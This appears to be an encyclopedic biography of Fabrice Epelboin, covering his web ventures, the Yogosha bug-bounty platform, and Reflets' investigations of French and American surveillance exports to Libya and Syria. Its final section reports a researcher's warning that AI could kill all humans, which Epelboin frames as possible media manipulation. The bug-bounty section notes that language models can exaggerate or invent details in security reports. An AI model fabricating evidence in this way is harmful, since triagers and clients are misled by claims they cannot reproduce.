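# Fabrice Epelboin: French technology entrepreneur, lecturer and commentator

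## Who is Fabrice Epelboin, and how did his career develop?

Fabrice Epelboin is a French internet entrepreneur, lecturer and commentator on technology. He edited ReadWriteWeb France, the French edition of the American technology blog ReadWriteWeb. For the French news site Reflets, he investigated the export of surveillance systems. He also co-founded Yogosha, a company through which organisations pay outside researchers to find security flaws. He has taught at Sciences Po, the Paris Institute of Political Studies, and French media often interview him about technology and politics.

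### Early work on the web

The fullest account of Epelboin's early career is Open World Forum's *Fabrice Epelboin*, a speaker profile from a Paris conference on open-source software. Speakers usually supply such profiles themselves, and few of its details appear elsewhere, so it is best read as his own summary of his work. The profile does not mention his education. It starts in the 1990s, when he was an editor and helped make one of the first French CD-ROMs, discs that publishers used to sell text, pictures and sound together before most homes had internet access.

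He began working on the internet in 1994, before the boom in internet company shares that collapsed in 2000. *Fabrice Epelboin*, a later profile from OuiShare Fest, a Paris festival on the sharing economy, likewise describes him as an entrepreneur active since before this internet bubble.

During those years he worked for two web agencies, firms that design and build websites for other companies. At Babel@stal he was a strategic planner and worked on sites for online commerce, trading and banking. In 1999, near the top of the boom, he joined Owendo. Open World Forum credits him with an important part in Owendo's stock market listing, but doesn't give his job title, the date of the listing or what he did to help bring it about.

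He also founded the website Prizzo.com, the consultancy Yades, and Bixmix, a planned platform and incubator for start-ups. Bixmix was still operating without publicity when the profile appeared. None of the three appears in his later profiles, and their fate is unclear.

### ReadWriteWeb France

By the time he spoke at the Open World Forum, Epelboin was editor and publisher of ReadWriteWeb France. Holding both roles suggests that he ran the French edition as a business as well as choosing its content. He also advised companies on internet strategy and social media. His session at the forum was titled "Datastream - My own private info". One of the event's leading sponsors was Bull, the French computer group whose subsidiary Amesys he later investigated for Reflets.

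The best-documented episode in the site's history is its coverage of the Tunisian revolution. Protests spread through Tunisia from mid-December 2010, after a young street seller in Sidi Bouzid set himself on fire when police seized his goods. President Ben Ali's government already censored the web heavily. Une mer et l'autre (2011) recounted in January 2011 that the government had blocked YouTube, Vimeo, Flickr and Dailymotion, and that Tunisians had named the censor "Ammar 404", after the error message shown in place of blocked pages. At the start of that month, the authorities began arresting bloggers.

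One of them was Slim Amamou. ReadWriteWeb France reported his arrest on 7 January. The article's web address identifies him as an author on the site, so Epelboin's publication was covering the detention of one of its own contributors. The same day, Marzouki (2011), in *Slim Amamou (and other bloggers) arrested in Tunisia*, shared the report with an international mailing list on internet rights, where Amamou had recently joined discussions. Her only other written source on the arrests was the Tunisia pages of Global Voices, an international citizen-media site. She added only that the police had held Amamou at the headquarters of the interior ministry.

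On 25 January, after Ben Ali had fled, Une mer et l'autre included ReadWriteWeb France in a list of ten important blogs. Most of the others were by Tunisians, among them the collective blog Nawaat and the anti-censorship magazine Takriz. The article described the French site as one of the most influential blogs on new technologies and their effect on media and society, though this was one writer's judgement, given without readership figures. The article also warned against giving the internet too much credit for the revolution, which it attributed first to the courage of the protesters and to years of struggle by trade unions, exiles and political prisoners.

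The French edition was thus active in January 2011, but its start and end dates are harder to establish. OuiShare Fest's profile of Epelboin introduces him as the co-founder of a security company and calls him a "former journalist", so his work as an editor had ended by then.

### Yogosha and the bug bounty

Yogosha's original business was the bug bounty, a scheme in which an organisation invites outsiders to attack its software and pays them for the flaws they report. For example, NodeBB, a small company that makes software for online forums, has offered bounties since November 2017 and sets out its rules in *Bug Bounty*.

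The organisation first decides which systems researchers may attack and which methods they may use, known as the scope. NodeBB allows tests only on a single demonstration site, which it resets every day and which runs the latest version of its software. Its main website and customer portal are out of scope, as are physical attacks and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access. The scope keeps attackers away from real customers' data and gives researchers permission for tests that could otherwise be a crime.

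A researcher who finds a flaw then writes a report. NodeBB asks for the full steps to reproduce the problem or, preferably, a command that triggers it, and does not accept videos.

The next step is verification, or triage. Someone at the organisation, or at a platform working for it, repeats the steps and decides whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and whether anyone has already reported it. In *Write triager-grade Bug Bounty reports with Claude Code*, written for YesWeHack, a rival of Yogosha, pwnii (2026) says that a triager needs reproducible findings and will reject claims without evidence. Generative AI has made this step harder, because a language model left to itself may exaggerate a flaw or invent details. YesWeHack offers a free tool that checks a researcher's report for missing evidence before it is submitted. NodeBB rejects all AI-generated reports.

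Payment depends on severity. NodeBB pays:

| Severity | Example | Bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A bug or poor practice that is not strictly a vulnerability | $0–32 |
| Medium | Exposure of private posts or email addresses | $64 |
| High | Taking over another user's account | $128 |
| Critical | Gaining administrator powers or downloading the site's database | $256 |

These are small sums. Meta, by contrast, paid out more than $2 million in 2022, according to slides from ARCSI (2024), a French information-security association. In either case, the researcher risks working for nothing, because a week spent on a system with no flaws earns no bounty. NodeBB may also turn down a valid report if someone else sent the same one first.

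A public programme is open to anyone, on the theory that more testers will find more flaws. In a private programme, ARCSI explains, the organiser invites researchers for their skills, experience or reputation, and so has closer control over who has access to a sensitive system. Yogosha chose the private model and, in *Our Story*, an older page on its website, calls itself the first French private bug-bounty platform.

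Yogosha's disclosure policy describes the company as only an intermediary between the "bug hunter" and the client, and disclaims responsibility for damage. Yogosha forbids researchers to break the law, disrupt services or compromise other people's data, and threatens legal proceedings against anyone who reveals confidential information outside the policy's terms. OuiShare Fest's profile pitches Yogosha as Uber for information security, "with hackers", because it matched customers with independent workers, as a ride-hailing company does.

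Accounts differ on who founded Yogosha and when. Zonebourse's *Yassir Kazar*, a page on a French-language financial data site, names Yassir Kazar and Fabrice Epelboin as the founders and gives the year as 2014. Yogosha's own older account says Kazar met an engineer, Kévin Liagre, in 2015 and founded the company that year. Its section "The Founders" lists Kazar as chief executive and Liagre as chief technology officer, but does not mention Epelboin. Yogosha's newer *About Us* page also gives 2015, but attributes the company to unnamed "entrepreneurs" and security enthusiasts. Kazar is the only co-founder named there, but the page covers only current management, so Epelboin's absence from it is weaker evidence that he was not a founder.

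Epelboin's profile on the 2014 OuiShare Fest website already describes Yogosha as a recent venture. That seems to favour the earlier year, but the profile is undated and may have been edited after the event. The accounts would be consistent if Kazar and Epelboin began the project in 2014 and Kazar and Liagre turned it into a working company the year after, but this is a guess. Zonebourse, like Epelboin's own profiles, supports his claim to be a co-founder. His duties at Yogosha, and how long he stayed, are unknown.

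Yogosha later raised €2 million, in January 2020, from Starquest Capital, Ze 12th Player, OneRagtime, Axeleo Capital and BNP Paribas, according to Nordic 9's *Yogosha raises €2M from ZTP and Starquest Capital* (2020). Harbour.Space's *Stephanie Hospital*, a university's profile of OneRagtime's founder, is consistent with that report, as it lists her as joining Yogosha's board in December 2019. The software directory Serchen gives total funding of 14.91 million, but without a currency or a breakdown by round, so it is weak evidence for a larger sum. The company may also have issued more shares, since its registered capital was €17,235 in the platform terms of Yogosha (2022) and €26,244 in an undated version of Yogosha's *Terms and Conditions of Use*, although it is unclear which document came first.

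Yogosha later expanded beyond bug bounties to offer penetration tests, in which a chosen team simulates an attack on a system, and vulnerability disclosure programmes, which give outsiders a safe channel for reporting flaws. According to Serchen, Yogosha has more than 800 vetted researchers. In January 2026, the company published an interview with the head of security at its client Scalingo, who valued bug bounties for the variety of testers they bring. In the preceding months, it had written about its work with the French IT group Sopra Steria and about a shared testing scheme for local authorities.

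Yogosha's website has since changed publisher. The original company, Yogosha, which earlier investors backed, had its registered office in Boulogne-Billancourt, outside Paris. By November 2026, Yogosha's *Terms and Conditions of Use* named a different company as publisher, S.A.S Yogosha by Creative, with its own registration number, a Paris address and a capital of €1,000. Kazar remains the director of publication, and the telephone number is the same. The terms give no reason for the change, which could follow from a sale, a reorganisation or something else.

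### Teaching at Sciences Po

Epelboin's teaching is somewhat better documented than his early business career. According to OuiShare Fest, he taught internet subcultures and the social and political impact of technologies at Sciences Po, and lectured at other universities and at conferences in France and abroad. *Internet, pouvoir et libertés*, an undated interview on the French defence website Theatrum Belli, also says that he gives courses at Sciences Po. It mentions his investigations for Reflets alongside the courses, which suggests that he was teaching while he was still active as an investigator.

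His rank is less certain. The French descriptions say that he gave courses or use the word *enseignant*, a general term for a teacher that covers both permanent staff and visiting practitioners. None describes him as a professor or mentions a research post. A part-time lectureship would fit this wording and his other work at the time, but the profiles do not confirm it.

It is also unclear whether he still teaches there. Atlantico's *Fabrice Epelboin*, his contributor page on the French news and opinion site, described him in the present tense as a Sciences Po teacher and Yogosha co-founder as late as June 2026. The text is undated but reads like an old one. It describes Yogosha as a start-up at the intersection of computer security and the sharing economy, much as the OuiShare Fest profile did, although the company had since moved into penetration testing and taken on large corporate clients.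 Atlantico may have left an early biography in place while adding his articles beneath it, 228 of them by that June.

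## What did he report about French surveillance technology?

Epelboin investigated surveillance exports for Reflets, a news site written by journalists and computer specialists. In February 2011, a month after ReadWriteWeb France covered the arrests in Tunisia, Reflets began reporting on sales of internet surveillance systems to dictatorships. Epelboin also discussed the site's findings with the American press.

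Epelboin's role in the site's investigations is less clear. Antoine Champagne, a journalist who also writes as Kitetoa, signed several of its articles on surveillance. In *Deep Packet Inspection*, he asked whether American technology had helped Egypt cut off its internet, and in *Network surveillance*, he examined Qosmos, a French company under judicial investigation over equipment for Syria. Reflets published other work on Syria under the byline "Rédaction", meaning the editorial staff. Epelboin may have contributed to any of these, but the claim that is clearly his, made in an interview, is about submarine cables.

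### How deep packet inspection works

Most of this reporting concerned deep packet inspection (DPI), which examines the content of internet traffic as it crosses a network, not only its addresses. A computer that sends an email splits it into small packets. Each packet has a header, which holds the addresses of the sending and receiving machines, and a payload, which holds a piece of the message. The machines that relay packets normally need only the header.

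In *Businesses and government are watching you*, Champagne explains DPI with a comparison borrowed from Jonathan Zittrain, an expert on internet law. Guests at a crowded party pass a beer from hand to hand to the person who ordered it, and out of politeness nobody drinks any on the way. With DPI, one of the guests can inspect the beer, water it down or give it to someone else.

An operator can monitor a whole country by placing a probe where most of its internet traffic has to pass. Reflets' *Bluecoat's role in Syrian censorship and nationwide monitoring system #OpSyria* describes such equipment at the very edge of the national network, where outsiders cannot detect it. The probe identifies the type of traffic each packet belongs to, and software reassembles the packets into emails, conversations and web pages. The Next Web's *How far Gadhafi went to monitor Libya’s Internet activity* (2011)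 quotes a manual from the French company Amesys that lists email, internet calls, chat and web browsing among the things its technology could record and analyse, and names Hotmail, Yahoo and Gmail.

The operator then has far more material than anyone could read, so the software has to search it. The International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH) reported in *L’affaire Amesys* (2016) that users of the Amesys system could pick out a group within the population by criteria they chose. A former French intelligence officer told the newspaper Le Figaro that the system found suspects by keyword.

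Encryption defeats much of this by scrambling the payload. A probe without the key cannot read the message, but it can still detect which machines are communicating, when, and how much data they exchange. Few people had this protection in 2011. Reflets wrote that most websites offered no encrypted version and that most Syrians did not habitually use one. Anyone watching the network could therefore collect passwords and read webmail.

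### Amesys and Libya

In 2007, Amesys, which later became part of Bull, signed a contract to supply Muammar Gaddafi's government with its Eagle surveillance system. According to FIDH, the company negotiated with Abdullah al-Senussi, the head of Libyan intelligence, whom a Paris court had sentenced to life imprisonment for terrorism.

On 30 August 2011, after rebels had taken Tripoli, The Wall Street Journal reported that its journalists had entered an abandoned monitoring centre and found training manuals bearing the Amesys name and files of intercepted messages. Some of the emails were to or from Heba Morayef of Human Rights Watch, according to The Next Web. She thought her messages were there because the authorities were watching two Libyans she wrote to, one in Benghazi and one abroad. The Journal reported that the Amesys equipment was installed in 2009 and that a South African company,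 VASTech, had supplied technology that captured 30 to 40 million minutes of telephone calls a month, so Eagle was one part of a larger system.

Reflets says it was the first to report the Libyan sale, and wrote in an early September 2011 article on Syria that it had published the news in May. The article's details do not match the later record very well. It described a French chief executive selling Gaddafi a nationwide monitoring device in Tripoli on 13 February 2011, more than three years after the contract Amesys has acknowledged. This may have been a further sale, or Reflets may have had the date of the original one wrong.

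Others have divided the credit differently. Billets d'Afrique, the newsletter of Survie, a French association that campaigns against French policy in Africa, says that Reflets revealed the affair, while FIDH starts its account with The Wall Street Journal. Reflets may well have identified the sale first, and the American reporters may then have supplied the physical evidence that brought it to a wider public. In *Question écrite n° 122726*, Paul, a French member of parliament, cited both the French media and The Wall Street Journal when he asked the foreign minister about the state's role in the sale.

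Amesys replied on 1 September 2011. According to AFP's *French spy-tech firm confirms 2007 deal with Kadhafi* (2011), the company admitted the contract but said it covered only "a small part" of Libya's internet connections. It said the equipment could not monitor satellite links, internet cafés, Skype or telephones, and that it had made the deal while Western governments were rebuilding relations with Libya. In a later statement, included in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amesys response re article alleging that Amesys sold surveillance equipment*, Amesys added that it had no control over how Libya used the equipment.

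Statewatch, a European civil-liberties group, doubted that the system was so limited. Amesys had spoken of "only a few thousand" connections, but WikiLeaks had released a 2008 company presentation titled "From Lawful to Massive Interception". The presentation is good evidence of what Amesys wanted to sell but weaker evidence of what it installed in Tripoli.

### The criminal case

FIDH and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, filed a criminal complaint on 19 October 2011 accusing Amesys and its management of complicity in torture. The Paris prosecutor opposed an investigation, arguing that selling equipment to a state could not in itself be part of a crime. An investigating judge opened one anyway in May 2012, and the Paris Court of Appeal allowed it to continue in January 2013.

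Five Libyans joined the case that month. FIDH says that security agents identified all five through their electronic communications, then arrested and tortured them during the 2011 uprising. Interrogators showed one of them, a student in Tripoli, printouts of her private Facebook conversations and played her recordings of her Skype calls. The recordings seem inconsistent with the company's statement about Skype, although the Libyan services might have obtained them in another way, such as through spyware on someone's computer. A sixth plaintiff described his arrest in December 2009. FIDH takes his account as a sign that the authorities were already using Eagle by then.

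The testimony is strong evidence that Libyan agents read private messages and used them in interrogations. Libya had several suppliers of surveillance equipment, so to convict Amesys, a court would also have to connect those messages to Eagle and find that the company knew enough to be an accomplice.

In 2017, the judges made Amesys an "assisted witness", a status in French law between witness and suspect. They charged the company, two executives and two employees in the summer of 2021. In November 2022, the Court of Appeal upheld the charges against Amesys and the executives but cancelled those against the employees. The judges later appointed a technical expert, according to *Amesys and two of its executives*, an entry in TRIAL International's database of international crimes cases. The case was still at the indictment stage when TRIAL International last updated the entry in April 2025,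 more than thirteen years after the complaint.

Exporting Eagle did not require a licence. The French authorities concluded in 2011 that it was not military equipment, and that the rules on interception devices did not cover devices for use abroad. Statewatch thought this contradicted an existing decree. In December 2013, France proposed adding such systems to the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which some forty states coordinate export controls on arms and sensitive technology, and the other members agreed.

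### Blue Coat in Syria

Reflets also investigated Syria with the activist hacker network Telecomix and the website Fhimt.com. In August 2011, they began publishing reports about devices from the Californian company Blue Coat, and they explained their method in enough detail for others to check it.

The team set up a server outside Syria and tried to reach it from two home computers inside the country, each with a different internet provider. Encrypted web requests arrived directly. Ordinary web requests arrived from a different address, belonging to the provider or the state telecommunications company, and carried a line of text identifying a Blue Coat device. The device had intercepted each request and passed it on without the user's knowledge. When one computer requested a page with "proxy" in its name, the request never reached the server.

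Reflets suspected that Syria was using DPI as well but said it could not confirm this. It also had no proof that Blue Coat had sold the devices directly to the government. In October 2011, Telecomix released 54 gigabytes of what appeared to be the devices' logs.

*Planet Blue Coat* (Marquis-Boire, Dalek and colleagues, 2013), a study from the Canadian research group Citizen Lab, credits all three partners and describes Blue Coat's response. The company first denied selling equipment to Syria, then acknowledged that at least thirteen of its devices were operating there. It said it had shipped them to a distributor in Dubai, believing they were for a ministry in Iraq. This admission makes the Syrian findings Reflets' best-confirmed on surveillance, though Epelboin's share in the work is unknown.

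In the autumn of 2011, Reflets announced that it had received death threats. Champagne wrote in *Reflets.info, french leading hack-journalism media, receives death threats* that two unconnected sources had overheard that the Reflets team and members of Telecomix would "get killed" if the site went on investigating DPI, Syria or Libya. Reflets called its lawyer and reported the matter, apparently through a *main courante*, a police log entry that falls short of a formal complaint. It also left copies of its files at the weekly newspaper Le Canard enchaîné. Champagne did not say who had made the threats or mention Epelboin.

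### The submarine-cable claim

Epelboin theorised that France still had a use for its Eagle surveillance systems after selling them. He described the theory to the Daily Dot, an American news site, in or after June 2013, and Hopkins reported it in *France's doubled fiber-optic networks suggest spying in Africa*. Epelboin said that wherever France had sold an Eagle system to a foreign dictatorship, a fibre-optic cable from Alcatel, then a French maker of telecommunications equipment, also reached the country. His guess was that the systems were "oversized in order to have a dual usage", so that the buyer could spy on its own population and French intelligence could copy and analyse the same traffic.

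Hopkins lists Libya, Benin, Morocco and Qatar among the countries where Reflets had detected such systems, but does not explain how Reflets detected them. Billets d'Afrique adds Gabon, also citing Reflets. Hopkins cites Kitetoa, who said that the cable to Tripoli could carry far more traffic than Libya's users could need and that its most likely purpose was to copy and redirect traffic. Hopkins gives no figures for the cable's capacity or Libyan demand, so readers cannot check the comparison.

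The overlap between Eagle and Alcatel is weak evidence, because Alcatel cables were common. A later Theatrum Belli article describes Alcatel's former cable business as one of three main suppliers in the world, with about a third of the market. If each cable had a one-in-three chance of coming from Alcatel, a country with three cables would have a 70% chance of at least one Alcatel connection. The chance that all four countries on Hopkins's list had such a connection would then be about 25%. The true odds were probably higher in West Africa, where Alcatel had installed both of the main coastal cables. Epelboin did not compare the countries that bought Eagle with similar countries that did not, which would have been a better test.

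French influence could also explain both purchases. Amesys said it preferred to expand where France or Europe had strategic partners, and the French operator Orange owns most of one of the two West African cables. A government close to France might buy its surveillance system and its internet connection from French companies without any secret link between the two deals.

Spare capacity has ordinary explanations too. Engineers design submarine cables to last 25 years, according to Télécom Paris Alumni, so a new cable needs room for future traffic. Cables also serve several countries. Billets d'Afrique says that the cable Reflets traced was the Europe India Gateway, which passes through Tripoli and Djibouti on its way to India, so much of its capacity would have been for users elsewhere. Dual use would not necessarily need a large cable either. Eagle selected messages before an analyst read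 them, and sending only the selected ones to France would take little bandwidth.

There is better evidence that French intelligence helped Libya use Eagle. Le Canard enchaîné reported in October 2011 that French military intelligence had helped set up the Tripoli centre, and the former officer who spoke to Le Figaro said "we" had put the whole country under surveillance. Neither account establishes that the intercepted messages went to Paris.

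Hopkins also reports that a French minister called Alcatel's network a critical part of the country's "cybersurveillance program". He was probably paraphrasing Fleur Pellerin, the minister for the digital economy, who discussed the sale of Alcatel's cable business in January 2013. Billets d'Afrique quotes a milder statement, in which she called the business strategic because it connected Africa and the French overseas territories, and added that there was also an issue "linked to cybersurveillance" and national security.

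Later reporting supports the idea that France was tapping submarine cables. The head of the DGSE, the French foreign intelligence service, told a parliamentary committee in February 2013 that his agency had built a large system for intercepting internet traffic. In July 2015, the magazine L'Obs described how the DGSE tapped the cables and said that a secret decree had authorised this in April 2008. The government denied that the decree existed. *Le Conseil d'Etat se penche sur le décret fantôme de la DGSE* (Zone d'Intérêt, 2016), a post on a French intelligence blog, quotes a former DGSE official as saying that the prime minister had approved the tapping in 2008 but had not put it in a decree, which would reconcile the two accounts.

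If the DGSE could tap the cables itself, it had less need for a customer's Eagle system, except to intercept messages that never left the customer's country. Amesys also said in December 2011 that only the Libyan authorities could use the equipment in Libya. The company had an interest in saying so, but Hopkins reports no document or witness that contradicts it.

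## What does he argue about technology and power?

Epelboin's most regular outlet appears to be Atlantico, which describes itself as a "liberal-conservative" general news site with a network of experts. His contributor page lists him as an interviewee, so many of the 228 articles there probably quote him rather than being written by him. It is unclear when he began contributing.

Few of his arguments can be traced to a dated text. The clearest example is a September 2026 article on AI. His views on French surveillance law, control of speech on social networks and dependence on American technology companies are much harder to document.

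### How the media present him

The media have presented Epelboin as an expert on fairly similar subjects over time. Theatrum Belli introduced him as a specialist in the social web, information warfare and how surveillance technologies affect governance around the world. By September 2026, Atlantico was calling him a specialist in the political uses of social networks and the geopolitics of "cyber".

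Atlantico's biography of him, published with his September article, calls him an "entrepreneur and teacher" and omits Yogosha and Sciences Po, both of which appear on his undated contributor page. He may have left both, or Atlantico's editors may have wanted a shorter description.

In late November 2026, Epelboin was the main guest on *Bistro Libertés*, a discussion programme presented by Éric Morillot, for an episode on "the new faces of censorship". *Les nouveaux visages de la censure avec Fabrice Epelboin* (2026), a post on AgoraVox's French video site, which publishes contributions from the public, includes the programme's description. It also calls him an entrepreneur and teacher, "but above all" a great specialist in high technology and cybersecurity. The other guests were the influencer Greg Tabibian, the journalist Didier Maïsto, the "citizen" journalist Jérémie Cohen, and Nicolas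 Conquer, founder of the organisation Western Arc. The description says that freedom of expression is increasingly under threat, but this is the programme's view, not a statement by Epelboin.

### The warning about human extinction

Epelboin's article on AI was about Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at the American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to *Un chercheur d'Anthropic démissionne brusquement*, a report from the French programming site Developpez.com, he accused both companies of "playing with our lives" by rushing to build a superintelligence that could improve itself.

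On 12 September, in Atlantico's *L’alerte Coxon décodée, manipulation médiatique et enjeux géopolitiques de l’IA* (2026), Epelboin questioned how the warning had spread so widely online. The article's introduction raises the possibility of a carefully orchestrated campaign, presumably meant to influence regulation and protect the American giants' closed models from Chinese open-source AI. The headline contains the stronger claim that there was "nothing spontaneous" about the affair.

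The commercial interest is plausible. The developer of an open model lets anyone download and run it, while a company with a closed model keeps it on its own servers and sells access. If a law required developers to monitor their users, or to withdraw a model that proved dangerous, the company with the closed model could comply fairly easily, but the developer of an open model could not recall the copies already downloaded. Public fear of AI could therefore lead to rules that favour the American companies, whether or not they encouraged that fear.

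But Coxon would be an odd messenger for such a campaign. He complained about the race to superintelligence and accused OpenAI and Anthropic, two of its leaders, by name. Rules strict enough to stop that race would restrict their work as well as their Chinese competitors'. The companies might still accept this risk if they expected weaker rules, or other people might have promoted Coxon's message for their own reasons.

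Coxon also had support from Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic and publicly shared his concern. CBS News reported the estimate in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. A coordinated campaign might well include a statement like this from a current employee, but one would also expect it if researchers at the company were sincerely worried, so it does little to settle the question. Evidence that people had planned the publicity together, or paid for it, would count for much more.

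A warning promoted by an organised campaign could still be sincere or correct. The headline and introduction discuss the motives behind the publicity, but not whether Epelboin thinks humans could lose control of AI or what he would do about it. The article's keywords include "superintelligence", "financial bubble" and "domestic interference", but they do not show his position on these subjects. He also seems to have contributed to another Atlantico article that month, about fears of extinction among the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI, since its web address lists him with four other people.
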